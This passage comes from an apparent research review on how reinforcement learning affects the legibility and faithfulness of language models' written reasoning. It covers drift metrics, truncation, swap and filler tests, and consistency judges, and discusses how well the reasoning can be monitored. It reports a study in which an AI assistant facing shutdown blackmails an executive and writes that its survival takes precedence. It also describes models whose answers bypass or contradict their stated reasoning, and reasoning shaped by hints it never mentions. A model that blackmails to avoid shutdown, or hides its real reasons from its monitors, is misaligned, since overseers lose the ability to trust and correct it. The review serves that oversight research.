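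In the same example, a drift limit of 1.61 would cap accuracy at 99%. The theorem is correct, but the limit may reduce reward only slightly. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they have not shown how steeply reward rises with drift, and that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They still count a change in the answers as language drift. They argue that if a model kept the usual human reasoning on a problem people usually get wrong, but added the right answer, it would be using that reasoning to mean something new.

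That is true of a model that keeps the faulty reasoning. But the model could also write correct reasoning that is clear even though it may be rare among people, such as a plain English proof that nobody has thought of before.

The reversed divergence is a more sensible measure. It reflects how surprising the model's texts would be if a person had written them. The perfect model in the example scores only log 2, or 0.69, because half of all human attempts look like its own. If people had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing the second model's gibberish, that model would score about 18. A limit of 0.69 on the reversed divergence would allow perfect accuracy, so the theorem's trade-off would disappear. Even if only one person in a million could solve the problem, the perfect model would score 13.8, which is negligible when spread over thousands of tokens.

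Whether readable reasoning costs performance is therefore a question for experiments. DeepSeek measured the cost of one intervention, a language consistency reward that it used in training R1:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}.$$

A 200-word text with 10 Chinese words scores 0.95 if the target language is English. The developers added this score to the rest of the reward, which is a strong incentive to stay in the target language. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, a wrong answer reasoned entirely in English would score as much as a correct one reasoned entirely in Chinese.

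When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained without this term, its language became steadily less consistent. Adding the term kept consistency stable, left performance on mathematics about the same and made performance on coding slightly worse. The comparison used one small model, so the effect on performance could differ at a larger scale. The reward also covers only one kind of readability. The refund agent's "marrow" text would receive the full reward because every word is English. Like the repetition penalty, the term also puts direct pressure on the reasoning.

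### Familiar tasks, new tasks and separate runs

Sullivan and Koller also propose that drift depends on whether the model can already do the task. If it can, reinforcement learning only has to make existing behaviour more common, so the model's language should hardly change. Training on a new task has to find new behaviour, which may bring new ways of using language.

They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each model five times with a variant of GRPO and five times by supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. The base models tended to answer a problem and then keep inventing new ones, so a model that had already answered correctly might only need to learn to stop. This was largely true of Qwen, whose first or last answer was correct on 61% of the problems before training, compared with 8% for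 Llama and 3% for Gemma.

To measure legibility, the researchers cut each reasoning text at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through. Three other small models then guessed the final answer from the partial text, without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. In a second version, the guesses came from the other four models trained from the same starting point with the same method.

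The last two columns of the table summarise the difference between the methods at checkpoints with similar accuracy. A negative number means the text was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Best after reinforcement learning | Best after fine-tuning | Difference, outside readers | Difference, readers from the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
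| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 | +0.39 |

The pattern fits the hypothesis. Reinforcement learning made the text harder to follow in Llama and Gemma, which were new to the task, but not in Qwen. Results from the other runs suggest that Llama and Gemma developed somewhat different habits in each run. If so, a developer can't assume that a model trained on the same tasks will be a good monitor.

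However, the evidence is weaker than it appears, because there is only one familiar case and Qwen differs from the other two models in many ways besides its skill at these problems. Training one model on both a familiar and an unfamiliar task would be a better test. Fine-tuning also teaches all five runs to imitate the same written solutions, so it isn't surprising that they can read one another's work.

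The legibility score also depends on how early the text starts calculating. In one published example, the fine-tuned Llama starts by working out that three customers bought three DVDs, while the version trained by reinforcement learning first states that there are eight customers on Tuesday, then that three bought one DVD each. Readers who see only the first half of each text will guess better from the one that calculates sooner, even if both are equally clear.

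Other examples contain odd language. In one, a Llama model writes that two fewer than 25 is "2 - 25 = 23", and in another it calls the price of grooming a dog "the total cost of the dog". The texts are still understandable, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift is much milder than in some frontier models.

### Whether odd text does any work

Removing strange text will lower a model's accuracy if the text helps the model reach its answers, but if it is a harmless leftover, better training could remove it without that loss. The second possibility is plausible because, when training gives every token equal credit, a useless word can spread by chance or through correlation with reward.

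The strongest version of the first possibility is that models are developing a compressed language. The reasoning of DeepSeek V3.2, a later model trained with a length penalty, looks like a possible case, but its abbreviations don't save tokens. In long logic puzzles, the model gradually drops verbs and spaces and shortens the names of animals. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each, and one passage takes 92 tokens in this shorthand and 89 with the words written out.

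Sceptics of the new-language theory argue that the model is imitating the way people write hurried notes. They also cite a Chinese phrase in a model's reasoning that contained a wrong character pronounced exactly like the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese phonetically, but a model doesn't type, so it probably learned it from human text.

Critics reply that drift doesn't have to make reasoning more efficient or produce a new language. Someone's private notes can become unreadable to others even if the writer isn't trying to shorten them, because nobody else has to read them. The changing meaning of "watchers" in o3's reasoning is a better example of this than abbreviations are, and it happened while OpenAI was training the model for capability. Repeated strings such as "disclaim disclaim" seem to have come mostly from later safety training, so they are poor evidence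 of the effects of outcome reward.

The two sides also disagree about what readable models show. The sceptics regard o3 as an outlier because many models from other developers, some of them more capable, write much closer to ordinary English. The critics answer that those developers may have trained their models to be readable. That may be true, but if the critics can explain every readable model by training that outsiders cannot check, no model could count as evidence against them. To settle this, a developer would have to publish reasoning from successive checkpoints of a run that used only outcome reward, along with the data that shaped the model's reasoning beforehand.

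In response to nostalgebraist, Jose pointed out that illegible reasoning might be better than stopping early but still worse than readable reasoning the same model could have produced. Requiring plain language would hurt performance only if illegible reasoning had an advantage over readable reasoning. Jose had looked for such an advantage by collecting 100 responses to each of 100 questions, and found very little overall relationship between legibility and correctness, although more legible responses did better on some questions and worse on others.

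Together with DeepSeek's measurement, this gives little reason to expect that keeping reasoning readable would greatly reduce performance in the models tested so far. Some odd words may still be useful, and checking that would require testing whether the model's answers causally depend on them.

### Measuring drift during training

The most direct measure is a legibility rating from a person or a language model. Ratings from different papers may not be comparable, because some judges look for meaningless text and others assess whether a person could follow the argument. A judge can also mistake difficulty for illegibility, as Jose's did. Including expert human solutions among the texts helps reveal this error, because a judge that gives them low ratings is reacting to the difficulty of the subject. It is harder to catch a judge that rates text as legible when its words have changed meaning.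 For example, a judge will pass a readable sentence about checking the scoreboard even if the model has come to use "scoreboard" to mean the reward.

A second option is to calculate how likely the reasoning is under the starting model:

$$\text{surprise} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi_0(z_t \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $n$ is the number of tokens. This resembles the reversed divergence, with the starting model standing in for human writers, so it doesn't penalise a model simply for being right more often than people are.

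The average can hide rare oddities. A single word with a one-in-a-million probability adds only 0.07 to the score of a 200-token text, so the least likely tokens are worth recording separately. Correct reasoning of a kind the starting model never produced will also score as surprising. Repetition has the opposite effect. After a few copies of "disclaim", the next one is easy to predict, so the score improves as the text gets worse. If the starting model was trained on an earlier model's drifted reasoning, the oddities it inherited will not score as surprising.

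Tracking word frequencies takes fewer resources. OpenAI compared the words in o3's reasoning with general web text and looked for extreme outliers. This works well for "overshadow", but ordinary technical terms will also stand out in reasoning about mathematics or code. The starting model's reasoning on the same prompts is a better baseline because the technical terms should appear in both.

However, a word's frequency doesn't show what the word means. OpenAI needed extensive manual review to notice words like "watchers" and "aggregator". It could then classify what each use referred to and compare checkpoints. A developer could do the same for any common word whose frequency is rising by reading about 20 uses from an early checkpoint and 20 from a late one.

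The last option is to test whether a weaker model can use the reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) collected about 84,000 reasoning texts from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic questions. It gave two small models, with 1 and 3.8 billion parameters, progressively longer portions of each text and measured how often they reached the correct answer. The average of this rate over all the portions is called the text's transfer utility.

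The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came second to last on this measure. More accurate models tended to score lower, but the correlation was only −0.39, and two of the four most accurate models, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, came first and third. A model can therefore be highly accurate and still write reasoning that a weaker model can use.

Roytburg and colleagues then asked small models to judge whether pieces of reasoning were correct. In mathematics, for errors the researchers had inserted, the share of the monitor's alarms that were justified had a rank correlation of 0.90 with transfer utility, and 0.84 after controlling for length. For errors the models had made themselves, controlling for length lowered the correlation from 0.87 to 0.48. On science questions, the relationship for inserted errors disappeared after controlling for length, probably because the small models lacked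 the knowledge to check the claims.

This measure can score readable text too low and unreadable text too high. A concise argument that any expert could follow may score badly because the weak model can't fill in the missing steps. A text that states the answer early will score well even if the rest is nonsense, though Roytburg and colleagues got similar rankings when they used only the portions before the answer appeared. The weak model may also solve the problem without using the reasoning, so the developer needs its score on the question alone for comparison. Sullivan and Koller prevented this by hiding the question. A text that another model can use may still be unreadable to people. Sullivan and Koller cite research in which prompting alone could compress text into a form that language models could read but people couldn't.

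As with the detector for template collapse, a developer can test these measures on known cases. They can create these cases from readable rollouts by replacing a few important words throughout with other common words (so that "late" becomes "hard" and "refund" becomes "pour"), inserting meaningless words, or translating a few phrases.

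## Testing whether the action depends on the reasoning

The refund agent that pays because a customer wrote in capital letters would pass every check described so far. The most direct way to detect this is to edit the agent's written reasoning and see whether its action changes.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) devised the tests that most later work builds on. They studied a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote about four sentences on average before answering. In each test, the tester edits the reasoning in a saved rollout, leaves the question unchanged, and has the model choose again.

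### Cutting the reasoning short

In a truncation test, the tester keeps only the first part of the reasoning and forces the model to act. Suppose an agent in a box-pushing game can push left or right, and writes ten steps of reasoning before pushing right. If it still pushes right with only the first two steps, the last eight didn't change the move. If it pushes left whenever the reasoning stops before step 7 and right whenever step 7 is included, something in step 7 probably mattered.

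Lanham and colleagues found that the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. How much the answers depended on the reasoning had little to do with how much it improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 point, but the answers depended on it more than they did in any other set except algebra.

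A truncated agent may also change its move because the abrupt stop confuses it. The opposite error, where the move stays the same by chance even though it depends on the missing reasoning, is common when there are only two moves, since a guess will match the original half the time. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) tell the model to stop reasoning and answer within 64 tokens, and define the commitment point as the first step after which this forced answer is correct. In the box game, a lucky guess after step 1 would put the commitment point there, even if the agent would have changed its mind at step 2. A safer measure is the first step after which the forced move never changes. Even then, the later steps may have been checks that found nothing wrong.

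Forced answers also hide changes in confidence. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026), the researchers instead use $p_k$, the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after the first $k$ tokens of reasoning. They compare it with $p_T$, the probability after all $T$ tokens:

$$\text{causal importance} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T).$$

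JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and can reach 1 when measured in bits. The score depends partly on the number of possible actions. An agent that stays at 50–50 between two moves and becomes certain only at the last token scores about 0.31. A model that goes from almost no chance of giving its answer to certainty at the same point scores nearly 1. A threshold chosen for open-ended questions will therefore make a two-move agent look less dependent on its reasoning than it is.

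Yu and colleagues applied this measure before and after outcome-reward training of a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 reasoning tasks. The score fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. They also trained models to answer directly. On tasks where the trained model's reasoning was both unimportant by this measure and too vague for another model to use, the reasoning model was about 5 points less accurate than the direct-answer model. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. This is good evidence that the low scores identified reasoning the model could do without.

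### Inserting an error

Lanham and colleagues took a model's reasoning, had another model add a mistake to one sentence, and then let the original model continue. In one example, the mistake changed a figure from 24% to 20%. The original model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2% and chose the wrong option. If an agent follows an inserted error in this way, its action depends on the written reasoning.

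*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes: the model ignores the error in its reasoning, notices and corrects it, or follows it to a wrong answer. A model that corrects the error gives the same answer as before, but it must have used the faulty text to find the error, so an unchanged answer doesn't mean that the model ignored its reasoning. The first two outcomes are hard to tell apart. When a language model classified the cases where the answer stayed correct, the share it labeled as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions it was given.

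The rate of followed errors is more reliable. For Gemma-2-9B, it was 4% on school mathematics, 22% on exam questions from many subjects and 41% on harder reasoning problems. In a random sample of the harder problems, human annotators reduced the rate from 44% to 24%, so the trend is probably less steep than these figures. But the model followed the same kind of numerical error 4% of the time in school mathematics and 65% of the time in multi-step arithmetic.

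Comparing checkpoints is complicated because a model's answers may depend less on its reasoning as training makes a task easier, even if nothing has damaged the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues saw a similar effect with model size. On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. A developer should therefore also compare checkpoints on problems that are about equally hard for each of them.

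Jia and Mu found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, followed only 3% to 17% of errors, and they attribute this to reinforcement learning. However, DeepSeek trained this model to imitate R1's outputs, and the errors were in the solution that the model writes after its main reasoning. The result is therefore weak evidence about how reinforcement learning affects a model's dependence on its main reasoning.

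### Swapping, rewording and blanking out the reasoning

Later researchers added a swap test, which the 2023 tests didn't include. The agent receives reasoning that it wrote in another situation, preferably one where it chose a different move. If it now makes that move, it may be following the text. But the text may also describe boxes and walls that aren't there, which could confuse the agent and make it change its move at random. Reasoning also tends to end by naming the action, so an agent could follow the swapped text by using only the words "so push left" and ignoring the reasons. Repeating the test with that line removed would check for this.

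In a paraphrase test, another model rewords the reasoning without seeing the question, so that it can't add a better solution. If the action changes, the exact wording may have mattered, as it would if the agent used a private code, or the paraphrase may have lost a fact. If the action stays the same, either the meaning was enough or the agent wasn't using the text at all, so the test is informative only when another test has already found that the action depends on the text. Lanham and colleagues found that rewording hardly affected accuracy on almost all their tasks. They reworded only the beginning of the reasoning and let the model write the rest, because the end almost always reveals the answer.

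The filler test replaces the reasoning with meaningless text of equal length, such as rows of dots. Lanham and colleagues used it to find out whether extra tokens improve accuracy just by giving the model more computation. Accuracy didn't rise, so extra computation alone couldn't explain the benefit of reasoning. Later researchers used the test to check whether the answer depends on the reasoning, treating a changed answer as evidence that it does. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a single set of three dots, citing evidence that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements, but this filler no longer matches the reasoning's length. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) matches the length by repeating one neutral token. It also forces the answer with the same ending after the reasoning and after the filler, so the ending can't explain a difference in answers.

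Replacing reasoning with filler can change an action just because the filler is strange. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026) gives an example from models that reason in internal states instead of words. Replacing all of one finished model's reasoning states with average values changed 0.4% of its answers, while replacing them with zeros changed 37%.

### Separating content from format

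Suppose swapping the reasoning changes the box-pushing agent's move in 40% of situations, while replacing it with filler of equal length changes the move in 35%. The filler contains no recommendation, so a simple interpretation is that 35 points come from losing the normal reasoning. That leaves at most about 5 points for the content of the swapped text, and confusing details in that text could account for some of those.

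The subtraction assumes that, content aside, a swap disrupts the agent as much as filler does. This may well be false, because swapped reasoning looks like ordinary reasoning. If its unfamiliar details disrupt only 10% of moves, content could explain the other 30 points. The subtraction also assumes that filler changes moves only by disrupting the agent, but filler removes the original reasons too, so some of its 35 points may come from the loss of content.

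Subtracting the filler rate from the swap rate can greatly understate how much the action depends on the reasoning. Suppose an agent always does what its reasoning recommends, and pushes left when there is nothing to read. If its reasoning recommends pushing right in 35% of situations and left in the rest, filler changes its move 35% of the time. A randomly chosen swap changes its move whenever the two texts disagree, which happens in 2 × 0.35 × 0.65, or 45.5%, of cases. The difference is only 10.5 percentage points, even though the reasoning determines every move.

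Choosing the replacement text by the move it recommends works better. This agent always changes its move when the new text recommends the opposite one, and never does when the new text comes from another situation but recommends the same move. In a real agent, the rate of changes in the second condition measures how much ordinary-looking text disrupts the agent, and the difference between the two rates measures the effect of the recommendation. If the agent samples its moves at random, the tester also needs to know how often the move changes without any edit.

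Distinguishing a 5-point gap from chance also takes a large sample. In 200 situations, the gap is ten moves, for example if 20 moves changed only with the swap and 10 only with the filler. If the two edits were equally disruptive, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time. With 2,000 situations and the same proportions, chance would almost never produce such an uneven split.

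### When the agent can stay silent

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, used a filler control on an agent with two actions. The agent follows a conversation between several people and decides at each point whether to stay silent or speak, for example to correct a fact or define a concept. The data contain about 173,000 decision points from roughly 16,000 synthetic conversations, and speaking is right at only about 13% of those decision points.

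The main model was Qwen3-8B, which can decide with or without written reasoning. Reasoning reduced how often the model spoke when it should have stayed silent from 99% to 23%, but increased how often it stayed silent when it should have spoken from 3% to 58%. On a scale from 0 to 1 that weights both actions equally, reasoning raised its score from 0.10 to 0.54. A version trained to decide directly scored 0.62, but left no reasoning to inspect. Before training, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-3-Nano also made better decisions with reasoning. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 did not reliably improve when asked to reason, and Llama-3.2-3B rarely followed the reasoning format.

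The dependence tests used only Qwen3-8B. Cutting its reasoning in half changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing the reasoning with filler of equal length changed 40.3%. Nearly all the changes were towards speaking, which is what the model does when it doesn't reason. Mendi and Bent conclude that the raw scores mostly reflected whether a normal span of reasoning was present. They attribute the 12.6-point difference to the reasoning's content, since keeping half the real reasoning preserved more decisions than filler did.

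This correction to the raw score is useful but may go too far. If the model stayed silent because of its reasoning, deleting that reasoning would also make it speak. A filler test can't distinguish this from the effect of a disrupted format. Swapping in reasoning that argued for silence in another conversation would have been more informative.

### Rewarding dependence

Mendi and Bent also tried to train the model to depend on its reasoning. They compared two rewards. The first was 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The second was the same, but added 0.3 for a correct decision if cutting the reasoning short would have changed it. They trained three times with each reward, using different random seeds. The table shows the filler-controlled dependence in percentage points, which was 12.6 before training.

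| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 |
| Accuracy and dependence | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 |

No run exceeded the untrained model. Runs with the dependence bonus averaged 8.4 points, compared with 2.9 for accuracy-only runs, but the three accuracy-only runs differed from one another by up to 18 points. The experiment can't show that the bonus helped, even relative to the accuracy-only reward. A significance test within one run is also misleading. All six results, including the negative one, were statistically significant across individual decisions, but another seed could reverse the conclusion.

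The bonus did not control for format, so the model could earn it by making its action depend on whether the reasoning span was complete. With only two actions, the bonus applied when the full reasoning led to the right decision and the first half led to the wrong one, so a model could also earn it by putting everything important in the second half.

Weak training may also have contributed. In the original setup, about 15 of every 16 groups of rollouts had no reward variance. A longer run with more varied rollouts reduced this to about 3 in 16. Decisions did not improve, but that experiment did not measure whether they depended on the reasoning.

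Other rewards have done better. When Yu and colleagues added their truncation score to the reward, the score rose and accuracy stayed about the same. The same format problem could explain that increase, but it wouldn't explain why another model could also recover more answers from the text. *CRoS* (2026) uses a reward based on scrambled reasoning and reports gains in both faithfulness and accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, its model scored 46.8%, compared with 41.8% for outcome reward alone and 43.8% for the best earlier reward of this kind. The negative result in *Why2Speak* is therefore evidence against one reward on one task, not the whole approach. All these rewards also put direct pressure on the reasoning.

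### Sufficient and necessary reasoning

Reasoning is sufficient for an action if someone could work out the action from the text alone. It is necessary if the model wouldn't have taken the action without the reasoning. "The target is to the right and the path is clear, so push right" is sufficient, but it isn't necessary if the agent would push right anyway. The refund agent's "marrow" text is necessary but not sufficient.

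To test sufficiency, Yu and colleagues delete the stated answer from the reasoning and give the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. If the two answers match, the reasoning counts as sufficient. Reasoning that only restates the question could pass this test, so they also use a version that removes paraphrases of the question.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, show how reinforcement learning can push the two properties in opposite directions. They had Qwen2.5-VL models with 7 and 32 billion parameters write about a photograph's quality and then score it. One reward was for scores close to the average human rating, and another was for putting pairs of images in the right order. Neither reward depended on the reasoning.

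In the swap test, each model scored an image after receiving its own reasoning about a different image. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings on one test set, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Model | Original reasoning, own image | Swapped reasoning, own image | Swapped reasoning, image it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B before training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
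| 7B, rewarded for scores | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 7B, rewarded for order | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| 32B before training | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| 32B, rewarded for scores | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Before training, the scores depended almost entirely on the text, even when it described the wrong picture. After training, the 7B models' scores depended mostly on the actual picture. The 32B model's scores still depended more on the text than on the picture, but this result comes from a single trained model of that size.

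Replacing all of the untrained 7B model's reasoning with filler raised the correlation slightly, from 0.60 to 0.65, and shuffling the words changed it by only 0.02. The model didn't need the text to judge an image, but misleading text could still override what the image showed. Testing only with filler would have missed this influence, while testing only with swaps would have overestimated how much the model needed its reasoning. These correlations cover a whole test set, so individual scores may have changed more.

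Li and colleagues then swapped reasoning between models given the same image. When the untrained 7B model received reasoning from the version rewarded for scores, its correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88, so training had made the text much more useful. But the trained model depended little on its own reasoning, since its correlation was 0.89 with that reasoning and 0.88 with the untrained model's. The 32B model depended more on its own reasoning, and its correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.66 when it received the untrained model's.

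Part of the gain in scores came from the models judging the image directly. A developer who only read the reasoning would have seen it improve, and might have assumed that this explained the better scores. The smaller effect of swaps could also mean that the trained models had got better at noticing when a description didn't match the picture. Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to how the finished models use the text, since writing it may still have helped the models learn during training.

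### Several routes to the same action

The main objection to all these tests is that a model may have more than one way of reaching an action. The refund agent could compare 12 with 30 internally and also write the comparison down. It would then still pay if someone deleted the text, even though the stated reason was true. Low dependence therefore doesn't prove that the stated reasons are false. Jia and Mu accept this and limit their claims to whether the text affects the answer.

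The written reasoning can also contain several routes to the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes experiments that edited one step at a time by deleting it, replacing it with filler, rewording it, or replacing the model's internal activity at that step with an average. The four edits had very similar effects on the outcome. The paper attributes this to redundancy, meaning that the model could often recover the answer from the other steps even without an important one.

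*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) partly solves this problem. It tests each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with small random changes to the numbers in them. Suppose the box-pushing agent checks the same route twice, and altering the second check doesn't change its action while the first is intact. If altering the second check does change the action once the first is wrong, the second was a working backup. This method helps when the written reasoning is redundant, but it can't show whether an unwritten calculation matches the written one.

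### Letting the model write the alternatives

Another objection is that edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write, so the model's reaction may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Jia and Mu reply that agents often have to continue from text they didn't write, such as faulty tool results or another agent's notes. They also found that adding 1 to a number misled the model about as often as more than doubling it, so the results don't seem to depend on how implausible the error was.

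A more general reply is to let the model produce the alternatives. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, cut the reasoning just before a sentence and have the model continue from there 100 times. They keep the continuations that replace the sentence with something different in meaning, and compare the resulting actions with those that follow the original sentence:

$$\text{importance} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{actions without the sentence} \,\|\, \text{actions with it}\big).$$

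They applied this to four models in a fictional office scenario. An AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and the researchers measure whether it blackmails him. They also inserted sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other contexts had almost no overall effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself wrote at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

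A model generates each word from the preceding text, regardless of who wrote that text, so pasting in a sentence would have the same effect as the model writing it. Resampling must therefore work better than handwritten edits because it finds sentences that fit the context. When a handwritten edit has no effect, the sentence may simply have fit poorly.

Deleting a sentence is also less effective than it appears, because the model often writes the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample until the idea no longer reappears, and count the attempts. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the blackmail. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. This suggests that the stated motive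 of self-preservation wasn't driving the blackmail, although the researchers caution that it could still play a role inside the model.

Resampling takes a lot of compute, since a 40-sentence rollout needs 4,000 continuations at 100 per sentence. It also can't test an alternative that the model never writes. If an agent is in the Echo Trap, all 100 continuations may repeat the same stock phrase, leaving nothing to compare. Artificial edits may be the only option for damaged reasoning.

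Showing that a model's answer depends heavily on its written reasoning doesn't prove that the stated reasons are complete. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a statement that a professor favoured option B. They selected 40 cases in which the model gave the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then added the reasoning, one sentence at a time, to a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more reasoning they added, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Some increase was inevitable, because the full text led to that answer, but the rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at the end. The model was using its reasoning, and the hint had influenced that reasoning throughout without appearing in it.

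## Checking whether the stated reasons fit the action

A reader can see some failures without editing anything. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives an example from a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. The model calculates X = −11 in its reasoning but gives 10 as its final answer. That answer is correct, so an outcome reward gives the response full marks.

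A consistency check can catch cases like this using only saved rollouts, so it takes far less compute than the editing tests. However, the refund agent that pays because of capital letters would still pass the check.

### Predicting a hidden action

The most reliable way to check consistency is to remove the action from the rollout and have a judge predict it from the reasoning and a list of possible actions. The judge can be a person or a language model. The developer then compares the prediction with what the agent did. If the refund agent writes that 12 days is under the limit and then refuses to pay, the judge will predict a refund, which won't match the refusal.

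The judge needs the option of answering "can't tell", so that lucky guesses about empty reasoning don't count as agreement. It also shouldn't see the customer's message, which may be enough to work out the decision. If the reasoning makes no sense without the message, the judge can be shown both, with its accuracy on the message alone as a baseline.

Overall agreement can be misleading when one action is much more common than the others. If the agent refunds 90% of claims, a judge that always predicts a refund will be right 90% of the time. Reporting agreement separately for refunds and refusals is better.

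If the developer leaves in the line that names the action, the test shows whether the agent does what it concluded. The developer can remove that line to test whether the reasons themselves point to the action, which is close to the sufficiency test that Yu and colleagues used. An agent that writes several vague sentences followed by "so refuse" could pass the first version and fail the second.

### Showing the judge both

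Evaluators more commonly show the judge the reasoning and the action together and ask whether they fit. This makes the judge more likely to accept an explanation because it sounds plausible. Suppose the agent writes "The policy has to be applied with care here" and refuses a refund. A judge that knows about the refusal may read the sentence as an argument for it, but might have read it as an argument for a refund if the agent had paid. A judge that has to predict the action before seeing it can't adjust its reading to match.

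As a compromise, Jia, Zhang and Jiang have a judge extract the conclusion of the reasoning, then the final answer, and then compare the two. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) do the same in *CORA*. This makes the judgment easier to audit, but the judge can still see the answer while it extracts the conclusion. Extracting the conclusion in a separate step, without showing the judge the answer, would fix this.

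Showing a judge both the reasoning and the answer matters less when the answers are clear-cut. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-32B both the reasoning and the answer to questions about images, and had it judge whether the two were consistent. Its verdicts matched the majority vote of three people on 91.8% of 600 examples. It missed only 8 of the 175 responses that people called inconsistent but flagged 41 of the 425 that people called consistent, so it was too strict overall. Because the people also saw both parts, this comparison would not reveal reasoning that misled both them and the model.

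Judges also need a rule for responses with no conclusion, and the three studies use different ones. Cao and colleagues count a response as inconsistent if either the reasoning or the answer contains nothing to extract. Jia, Zhang and Jiang leave out responses without a valid answer. Zhao and colleagues count a missing answer as inconsistent but empty reasoning as consistent. Under that last rule, a model that stopped reasoning but still gave answers would get a perfect score. A developer should report empty reasoning separately, and shouldn't compare rates from studies with different rules.

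### Consistency during training

Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on about 47,000 questions about counting and spatial relations. Some runs added 2,100 geometry problems. A correct answer in the right format earned a reward of 1, and the reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. They then used Qwen3-32B to judge responses from successive checkpoints on five benchmarks.

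Accuracy rose during training, while consistency between the reasoning and the answer generally fell. Adding geometry problems, which usually require explicit reasoning, improved accuracy but didn't stop the decline. Zhao and colleagues call the decline a loss of faithfulness, by which they mean a loss of this consistency. Results varied a great deal between random seeds, sometimes more than between datasets, so the size of the decline in any one run is uncertain.

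Jia, Zhang and Jiang found the same pattern in the same base model trained on different data. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, with 500 questions from each. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Training | Correct | Correct and consistent | Correct but inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 47.3% | 1.7% |
| Outcome reward | 53.6% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Outcome reward plus ranking by a judge | 55.9% | 54.7% | 1.2% |

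With outcome reward alone, accuracy rose by 4.6 points, but the share of responses that were both correct and consistent rose by only 0.1 points. Almost all of the net gain in accuracy came from correct answers that the reasoning didn't support.

Cao and colleagues examined about 719,000 responses from the early, middle and late stages of training four Qwen vision-language models. Disagreement between the reasoning and the answer persisted throughout training and often became more common. When the two disagreed, the answer was correct more often than the reasoning. This suggests that the models could reach an answer without relying on the conclusion they had written down, and that the reward had improved this ability.

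A test from Zhao and colleagues makes it easier to see when a model's answer bypasses its written reasoning. They started the model's reasoning with a false statement and let the model continue. In one case, the false statement was that some yellow apples were at the top of a picture. SpaceR, an open model trained by reinforcement learning, argued that the apples were at the top, then gave the correct answer, "bottom right". Among the open models, those whose accuracy held up best in this test were also the least consistent between reasoning and answer, even on ordinary questions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have ranked these models as the most robust.

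Closed models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were much more consistent. But their developers don't publish the models' full reasoning, so Zhao and colleagues asked the models to write reasoning as part of their responses. The comparison may therefore be weak evidence about the reasoning these models do before they respond.

Most of this evidence comes from vision-language models, which can sometimes answer by looking at the image. Mismatches also occur in text-only models. *CLARity* (2025) trained language models on specialist exam questions and distinguished several kinds of mismatch. In one, the model reasons that several options are plausible but includes only some of them in its answer. In a more serious one, the model settles on certain options in its reasoning but gives a different one as its answer. Recording these separately is useful because the milder kind may only mean that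 the model left out the last step of its reasoning.

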